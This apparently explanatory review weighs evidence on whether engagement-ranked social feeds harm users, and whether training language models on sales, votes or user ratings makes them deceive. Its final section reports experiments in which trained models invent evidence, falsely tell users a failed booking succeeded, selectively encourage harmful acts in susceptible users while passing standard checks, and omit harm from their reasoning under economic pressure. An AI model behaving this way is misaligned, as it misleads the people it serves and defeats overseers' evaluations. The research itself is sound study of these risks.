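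Their conclusion did not change, but it now depends more on how hard it is to change behaviour. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

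The claim that advertising hardly changes what people do is in tension with the platforms' case. If it is true, Meta's extra conversions may come mostly from people who were going to buy anyway, which would mean advertisers are gaining less than they think. The sceptics have less reason to be unconcerned if targeted advertising works as well as Meta says. Both views can be right, since it is easier to influence which boots people buy than which party they support. But in that case, the reassuring evidence about elections does not extend to scams, diets or gambling.

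The sceptics limited their claims. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan made exceptions for nonconsensual sexual images and voice-cloning scams, which can do harm even when a single fake is sent only to one victim's family.

### When the platform does the distributing

The claim that distribution is the bottleneck depends on creators having to build a following or buy reach. A ranked feed can give them an audience without either. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023 that on platforms such as TikTok, "it only matters what the content is, not who created it", so platforms are likely to recommend generated videos that people engage with. Simon and Altay put great weight on people's reliance on sources they trust, but this protects people less in a feed where half the posts come from strangers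 than in a feed of accounts they follow.

Limited attention does not solve the problem, because it limits how many posts people see but not what share of them are generated. Suppose someone sees 100 posts a day, and generated posts rank as well as others. If generated posts grow from a tenth of the candidates to half, the person sees 50 of them instead of 10, without spending more time or asking for anything different. Sceptics could reply that generated cat videos would then mostly replace other cat videos. That is right if the new posts resemble the old ones, but not if the harmful ones among them rank better than average.

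There is some evidence that people engage with the extra content. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that posts with more signs of AI writing received more reactions and comments than other posts by the same person. The heaviest users of AI also posted more often. AI use was higher in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain, so it is more common in some of the countries where the sceptics have the least data. The comparison cannot establish that AI caused the engagement, because the AI-assisted posts were longer and asked more often for comments, shares and follows, and people may use AI for the posts they care about most. The study also did not measure whether the posts were true.

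The record of all-AI video feeds slightly favours those who think the danger is overstated. Trust and safety professionals told Michigan Public (2025) that OpenAI's video app, Sora, would make deepfakes the norm, and that people might disengage from social media as a result. *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale* (Barrington and Farid, 2026) recounts that Sora was in high demand at first, but that OpenAI was closing it by March 2026. The closure is only weak evidence that viewers lost interest, because a company can close a popular product that costs too much to run.

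Political advertisers buy their audience, so they don't need a feed's ranking algorithm to reach people. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-generated political ads in the midterm campaign, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). The increase shows that campaigns now find the technology useful, but not that the ads deceived or persuaded anyone. After the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still described the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

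Falsehoods may also matter even if they don't persuade anyone. Researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. An experiment that measures only votes and opinions would not detect a change in what people talk about.

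### The questions that divide the three positions

The critics, the platforms and the sceptics disagree about values in places, but much of their dispute turns on facts that someone could measure:

1. Do people, on reflection, want what engagement ranking shows them, or would they be better off with a different feed?
2. How many of the purchases that platforms credit to their ads would have happened anyway, and how many do buyers regret?
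3. Does training a model on clicks or sales make what it writes less true?
4. Do generated and personalised messages change what people do when they are free to scroll past?
5. As generated posts fill ranked feeds, does the harmful share of what people see rise, fall or stay the same?
6. Do the gains in moderation hold up when outsiders measure them, in languages other than English as well?
7. Does harmful content earn a platform enough that removing it would cost real money?

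## Does feed ranking harm the people who use it?

A ranked feed could harm people through what it shows them and through how that content affects their opinions, moods and behaviour. The evidence about what feeds show is much firmer than the evidence about their effects, because researchers can study what feeds show fairly directly by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one. Studying the effects takes a long experiment, and small effects are hard to distinguish from none.

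### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends and relatives. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to value that time more. Documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed in 2021 show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*).

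Facebook staff had a little over a month to decide how much each reaction should count. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with the company's own experiments. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a comment of about five words or more earned 30, whether it contained congratulations or insults. Facebook then adjusted the total for how well the people knew each other, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers.

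The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests that August, comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users generally rose. Posts from close contacts were more trustworthy than those from distant ones, and people found them more meaningful. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. Its data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured. In November, an internal memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers.

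Publishers and politicians adapted to the new formula. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that a post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the formula had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Both sources had interests of their own, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a party that attacks its opponents may be glad to blame an algorithm. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan separatism, which could explain the rise by themselves.

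Facebook's internal tests are better evidence, because staff changed the ranking formula and recorded what happened. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. When staff reduced this part for political and health posts, false content spread less, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other subjects if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Tech Policy Press also reports that removing some of the rewards for engagement reduced reports of bullying and views of violent or graphic content.

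From 2017, Facebook's feed ranking counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a like, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. "Angry" was the least used of the emoji reactions, but it was "much more frequent" on posts containing political and health misinformation, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. Facebook later cut the weight of an angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in a revision planned for October 2020, to zero.

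A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded content they considered harmful. The documents support that claim well, though they contain much less evidence about how the content affected the people who saw it.

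### What people say they want to see

Outside researchers can make a similar comparison without a leak. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of them in random order.

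The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
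| The reader's view of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows concern whether people, on reflection, want what engagement ranking shows them. Overall, they preferred the engagement-ranked selection to the chronological one by a very small margin, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological one. That is hard to reconcile with the defence that a feed simply gives people what they ask for, at least on politics.

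Asking people what they want would not solve every problem with ranking. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so available. It contained less anger and partisanship than the ranked feed, but nearly all of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the opposing side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side were about as common as in the ranked feed. People might have chosen polite tweets from the opposing side if the pool had been larger, but few were available.

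The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers saw each feed at only one moment. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because ranked feeds influence which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, and so already affect the chronological feed.

The same data help explain why right-leaning accounts gained reach in Twitter's ranked feed. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones. Elon Musk's tweets appeared in 94 of their 376 chronological feeds and 179 of their ranked feeds. Right-leaning accounts' overall advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification, how agitating an account's posts were, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. This is a correlation,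 but it suggests that the ranker favoured agitating posts and accounts Musk engaged with more than it favoured a political position.

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 X users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used an LLM to detect the same values in posts. People's own order of values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with the values that the ranked feed promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

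Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. If someone replies to a post to object to it, and the system counts the reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show them more such posts. Comments on Facebook seem to have had a similar effect. The evidence from X is thin, however, because the researchers recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people, and fewer than 7% of the reactions (about 65) were replies. They say the explanation needs to be tested in an experiment.

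### An audit with AI agents

People differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether a feed is responding to someone's politics, age or past behaviour. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, created 1,120 X accounts and had GPT-4o operate them. Each account had one of 14 personas based on census data and surveys of political opinion. For 24 days from the US election of 5 November 2024, the accounts alternated between X's ranked "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. GPT-4o could like a post, follow its author, open the replies or move on.

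| Content | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You feed | Implied share of For You feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | 6.1% |

In every hundred posts, the ranked feed contained one to two more toxic posts and four to five more polarising ones. The estimated increase in toxic posts is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 70%. Ranking increased toxic content by 80% for accounts with left-leaning personas but had no clear effect for right-leaning ones. Changing only an account's displayed age, gender or location made no consistent difference across personas.

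The method has weaknesses. All the accounts were new, the period was unusually political, and the instructions pushed the agents to react to at least one post in five. A different model might have reacted to other posts and so trained the feed differently. The For You feed also draws on strangers' posts, so the figures reflect every difference between the feeds, including where the posts come from.

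Even so, the result agrees with what Milli and colleagues found nearly two years earlier by a different method. X's ranked feed showed people more hostile political content than they would have seen from the accounts they had chosen to follow. TikTok's recommendations also had a partisan skew. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with test accounts and found that TikTok treated accounts that started with Republican videos and accounts that started with Democratic ones asymmetrically.

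### Misinformation

The case that feed ranking harms users is weaker for falsehoods than for hostility. Li and Gao looked at 18,884 tweets from the 2024 election campaign that linked to news sites of known reliability. Tweets linking to unreliable sites received, on average, about a third as many views as those linking to reliable ones. A false story can still spread too far in a feed that favours reliable news, so Li and Gao also asked whether unreliable links would receive less exposure if the platform combined its predictions differently.

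Li and Gao suspected that the choice of ranking formula would affect how far unreliable links spread, because these links attract a different mix of reactions than reliable ones. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, retweets and quotes when the link was unreliable and 46% when it was reliable. A formula that adds up weighted reactions can still rank a tweet with few replies highly if it has many likes and retweets. Li and Gao could not test another formula on X's users, so they rebuilt the 2023 ranker, trained it on tweets from the campaign and simulated how posts would spread.

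Changing the weights seldom helped, and 74% of the 2,083 alternative settings shifted exposure towards the unreliable links. A rule that marked a post down unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes did help. At its strictest, it cut the unreliable links' share of exposure by about 8% in relative terms. If the simulation is right, ranking posts by adding up reactions gives misinformation a modest advantage.

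Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought. Epstein and colleagues found that people often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and Facebook's experience with comments was similar. A rule that rewards posts expected to get replies might therefore reduce unreliable links but increase quarrels. The simulation doesn't show whether this would happen, because it measured the reliability of sources, not the tone of the conversation.

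On Facebook and Instagram, ranking may have reduced exposure to unreliable sources. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, people who switched to a chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023).

### Effects on political attitudes

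That experiment was one of several that academics ran with Meta in 2020. Researchers led by Andrew Guess of Princeton moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other.

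Two related experiments on Facebook gave similar results. In one, which involved about 23,000 users, researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months. That group saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less, but their opinions did not measurably change, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports the other experiment, which involved 23,377 users. From late September to late December 2020, researchers reduced how much one group saw from sources that shared their politics and left a control group's feeds unchanged. They also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

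These were large, careful experiments, and they are evidence against the idea that a ranked feed quickly makes its readers more extreme. They cannot rule out slower effects. A rise in polarisation of 0.02 standard deviations every three months would be very hard to detect, but it would reach 0.8 standard deviations after ten years if the increases added up without fading. Nobody has shown that such effects add up, and people may adjust to a feed and stop changing.

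The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. A party that posted more attacks because Facebook's formula rewarded them would have kept doing so, and people with chronological feeds would still have seen the attacks. If ranking does harm mainly by changing what politicians and publishers produce, such experiments would miss most of the harm.

### Switching the algorithm on

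People in the Meta experiments had used ranked feeds for years before the researchers switched them off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the ranked feed on as well as off. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They did this without X's help, using the option that lets anyone choose between the two feeds. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one.

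For people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would take someone from the exact middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The changes in individual answers give a better sense of the size:

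| Outcome for people who began on the chronological feed | Stayed | Switched to ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican issues among a person's policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Switching the ranked feed off had no such effect on people who had been using it. Their combined measure of political views changed by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. Neither switching the feed on nor switching it off affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or wellbeing.

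A political shift in either direction is not a harm in itself, but this shift to the right matters because it shows that a company's choice of ranking can move users' opinions in a direction they did not choose and may not notice. Whether the participants ended up better or worse informed is a separate question, although news organisations' share of posts fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%.

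### Why switching it off changed nothing

The most likely explanation is that a ranked feed changes which accounts people follow, and they keep following those accounts after the ranking is turned off. When someone switches from a chronological feed to a ranked one, they start seeing posts by strangers, including conservative activists. They follow some of these strangers, whose posts then appear in both feeds. Turning off the ranking later removes posts by strangers they didn't follow, but not posts by the accounts that made the strongest impression.

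Gauthier and colleagues found signs of each step. People who switched to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who did not. At the end, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched (a relative increase of 60%). People who left the ranked feed showed no corresponding change in whom they followed.

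The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The data on followed accounts cover fewer than half of the participants, the comparison of feeds uses a much smaller group, and nobody randomly assigned people to follow activists. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were also already slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got the same results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control. Perhaps people with that trait react more strongly to a ranked feed.

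If the explanation is right, the Meta experiments showed only that removing ranking for three months does not undo any effects it has already had. The explanation would also fit a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised, since leaving also removes the accounts they followed. But X's feed in 2023 may simply have had different effects from Facebook's in 2020. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which happened to be conservative content in that place and year. On another platform, or in another country, the same mechanism could favour the left.

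The unchanged polarisation is harder to interpret. People's feelings about the parties may be too settled to move in seven weeks, although a separate experiment did change them by moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed. Alternatively, the ranked feed X used may have differed too little from the chronological one in how prominently it showed hostile posts to have a visible effect.

### Young people's mental health

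These experiments provide little evidence about teenagers. Participants in the X study were about 50 years old on average, and most research on young people's mental health covers social media as a whole, of which ranking is only one part.

One of the strongest causal studies examines early Facebook, when students could look at one another's profiles but no algorithm chose what they saw. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. In a 2022 paper, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not. They found that its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Their evidence suggested that the cause was unfavourable comparisons with other people, and a feed without sponsored or recommended posts could still encourage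 such comparisons.

Researchers who paid people to leave social media have found effects of a similar size. Before the 2020 election, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid about 35,000 adult users of Facebook and Instagram to deactivate their accounts, some for one week and others for six. The six-week group reported feeling better than the one-week group, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These are effects of the entire service, including messages from friends, advertisements and the time it takes up.

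A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the wider literature and concluded in December 2023 that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Earlier that year, the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had considered much the same literature and warned that nobody could conclude that social media was safe enough for children. The two positions are compatible, since research can fail to prove harm without showing that social media is safe.

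Experts also disagree about what a small average means. An average decline of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or equally that one person in 20 gets worse by a full standard deviation, a serious change, while the other 19 are unaffected. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, holds a view close to the second. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), she accepts that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for the vast majority. She adds that using the word too freely makes it harder to hold platforms responsible for the children who are really in trouble. Techdirt's article is an argument against the 2026 jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube, not a review of the research.

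Haidt believes the harm is much larger than the experiments suggest, partly because it is collective. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own loses touch with friends who still use it, so a study of individual quitters may find little benefit even if the whole class would be happier without it. The same problem limits the 2020 political experiments. It is a good reason not to treat small effects as conclusive, but it does not show that the collective effect is large. Testing that would require experiments on whole schools or towns.

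Companies have their own evidence, most of it unpublished. The documents that Haugen disclosed included surveys in which teenage girls linked Instagram to a worse view of themselves, according to the encyclopedia article *2021 Facebook leak*. The girls may be right about the cause, but a survey cannot show how they would have felt without Instagram, or whether ranking the same pictures differently would have helped.

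### Myanmar

The most serious accusation of harm from a feed concerns Myanmar, where an army campaign that began in August 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Facebook admitted that year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

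Facebook also understood Myanmar poorly. Ethan Zuckerman, a media researcher quoted by Metz, notes that people there used the site more for news than to keep up with friends. Facebook had based its 2018 formula on the assumption that people used it to keep up with friends. According to an internal note from 2019, people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but the formula still gave it the same weight as the other emojis.

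These failures are well documented, but nobody has measured how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, let alone with a chronological feed. The ranking formula introduced in January 2018 came too late to have caused the violence of August 2017. The nearest causal evidence comes from Germany, where the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when online hostility to refugees was high, attacks on refugees rose more in places with heavy Facebook use, and that this link weakened during internet outages. Their work makes it more plausible that social media can contribute to violence, but it does not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of being able to post and share, and it cannot provide an estimate for Myanmar.

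### How old the tested systems are

Nearly all of this evidence concerns rankers that the companies have since replaced or changed. Facebook's internal tests date from 2018 to 2020, and the academic experiments with Meta from 2020. The studies of X cover periods between February 2023 and November 2024, more than a year before the company published the transformer that now ranks its posts. No experiment described here compares how an LLM-based ranker and an older one affect users.

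Li and Gao come closest, using a simulation. They repeated their analysis with a transformer in place of the older neural network, and the weighted sum still favoured unreliable links compared with their alternative rule. They also tried the weights that X published in August 2026, which barely changed the order of posts (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.995) or the balance between reliable and unreliable sources. These results suggest that the older findings on misinformation may still apply, but they don't show whether the findings on hostility or opinions do.

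Better predictions of how users will react to posts could make feed ranking more or less harmful. Feeds would show more of the posts that provoke replies, but fewer of those that people block or report. The posts being ranked have also changed. Much of the evidence predates the spread of AI-written posts, and all of it predates feeds like Vibes.

Repeating the experiment on X would now be difficult. It worked because a quarter of the participants were using a chronological feed when it began, and even they had probably seen the ranked feed before, since it is the default. After ten years of ranking, few users have chosen the accounts they follow without an algorithm's help.

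## Does training for sales and engagement make models deceive?

Outsiders can't check whether training on clicks made AdLlama's ads less accurate, so some researchers have built small simulated markets. One model writes ads or posts, other models play the audience, and the researchers train the first model to write what the audience prefers. They can then count how often it misstates the facts before and after training.

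El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this question on two small open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description. In the elections task, it wrote a short campaign speech from a congressional candidate's biography, and in the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. El and Zou told the model to write text that would win customers, votes or likes, but also to stay faithful to the source.

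The model wrote two versions each time. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, with personas from a collection of fictional characters that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each commented on the two versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on these responses in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

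After training, each model competed against its untrained version on about 1,000 new products, candidates or articles, and a larger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harm. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. "Misleading claims" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks. "Other harm" means populist language in elections and encouragement of unsafe acts on social media.

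| Task | Model | Training | Win rate | Misleading claims | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | not measured |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | not measured |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | not measured |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | not measured |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
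| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
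| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which supports the general claim. But most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and they are not closely related to the size of the performance gains. Qwen's sales pitches became barely more persuasive, but misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 14 per thousand pitches. Llama's pitches improved most with rejection fine-tuning, but misrepresentation rose by only about 1.25 per thousand.

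The abstract, which El and Zou kept unchanged for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests a closer link because it pairs results from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where deceptive marketing rose 5.7%, and the 14.0% figure comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from a single run.

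That run, Qwen with text feedback, is the strongest evidence in the study. The share of posts with disinformation nearly tripled from 17 to 48 in a thousand. But Llama, with the same training on the same task, also won more contests than before, while its share of posts with disinformation fell from 78 to 55 in a thousand. The two models' rates started far apart and ended close together, perhaps because the simulated audience liked a certain amount of numerical detail and training moved the models towards it from opposite sides.

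### What the judge counted

GPT-4o flagged a post as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. In El and Zou's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The rule would also flag a true figure the model had learned elsewhere, and would miss an invented quotation. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", which a candidate may sincerely mean.

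El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 20 texts for each measure, half flagged and half not, and found good agreement on most measures. But ten unflagged texts are too few to reveal rare misses. If GPT-4o missed disinformation in two of every hundred of Qwen's original posts that it left unflagged, it would have missed more cases than it caught. El and Zou repeated the scoring three times but report no repeats of the training, so it is unclear how much the results of a second training run would differ.

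El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as often on average, but harm increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism still rose. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Real audiences could differ from both simulated ones, partly because people know things from other sources and may punish an invented claim, as El and Zou point out.

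People preferred the trained sales text. El and Zou showed 38 paid participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the original Llama and one by Llama after text feedback. The participants chose the trained version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. El and Zou calculated their p-value of 0.00016 as if answers from the same person were independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Still, the match suggests a company could use simulated customers to train a model that sells more to real ones.

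The participants did not judge honesty, and deception can hardly explain their preference, because only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation at the rate GPT-4o measured. Disinformation also explains only a small part of the 7.5 points that Qwen's posts gained. Training added disinformation to about 3% of the posts. If every one of those posts won its contest because of the false number, and would otherwise have had an even chance, the false numbers would account for about 1.6 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. So in these markets, the harm that GPT-4o detected looks more like a by-product of training than the source of the profit.

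### A courtroom where invention pays

Making up facts was rewarded far more in a later experiment. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in 1,221 criminal cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so invented items are fairly easy to identify. The prosecutor argued for three rounds before a larger model playing a juror. After each round, the juror stated the probability of guilt, and reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for increasing it.

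A model with 4 billion parameters raised the estimate of a juror who started at 10% by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after it. The trained model invented more than six claims per case, up from about one. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, it cited a handwritten note and a "public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence. A model with 8 billion parameters changed in much the same way. After training, both models also invented more claims when Wei and colleagues had them sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

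Part of the reason is probably that the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Few shoppers assume that an advertisement is true, but a reader scrolling past a post about distant events may be no more able to check it than the juror was.

Across 8,800 conversations, appeals to logic were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were false information and misrepresentation. The reward did not distinguish between honest and deceptive arguments, so training could lead the model to rely on whichever kind it found first.

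"Deception" may be the wrong word for some of these inventions. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true. Versions with more training wrongly accepted more of these claims than earlier versions did, so training had made them worse at recognising inventions as well as more likely to produce them. The distinction makes no difference to someone who is misled, but it matters for any remedy that relies on a model's ability to identify its own false statements.

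### Commercial pressure without training

Instructions that mention money can have a similar effect. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put ten models under economic pressure to survive by posting memes. All ten chose the harmful meme more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average, and frontier models became less likely to mention the harm in their reasoning.

Other results are more reassuring. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents with a private business objective, such as avoiding cash refunds. The researchers counted a lie only when the model had already shown it knew what the customer was owed. GPT-5.5 never lied in the scored conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half. Capable models can evidently resist such pressure, though the study did not train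 them for sales.

The same researchers did train Llama-3.1-8B, one of El and Zou's two models. When they rewarded it for conversations that ended the way the company wanted, it still lied about half the time, as it had before training. When they used conversations in which customers got what they were owed, the most effective method cut the rate from 51% to 40%. The first result counts against the idea that any commercial reward makes a model lie more. It is not decisive, because only a tenth of the original conversations ended the company's way, so the model had few examples to learn from.

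### Learning whom to mislead

Averages like these can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the ticket-booking software returned an error, and users gave the model poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about wanting to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated the model highly when it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

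Most people would not rate a counsellor that way, so Williams and colleagues also ran a test in which only 2% of users were susceptible and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and continued to advise everyone else appropriately. It told the two groups apart by clues in their background, such as signs of gullibility. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, this model scored no worse than the original. A spot check could easily miss the problem too, because if one conversation in 50 is harmful, a random sample of 20 has a two-in-three chance of containing none.

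*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) predicts from theory that when a model cannot distinguish between types of users, training will make its responses suit an average of those types. Some users' desire for validation could then affect the advice that everyone gets.

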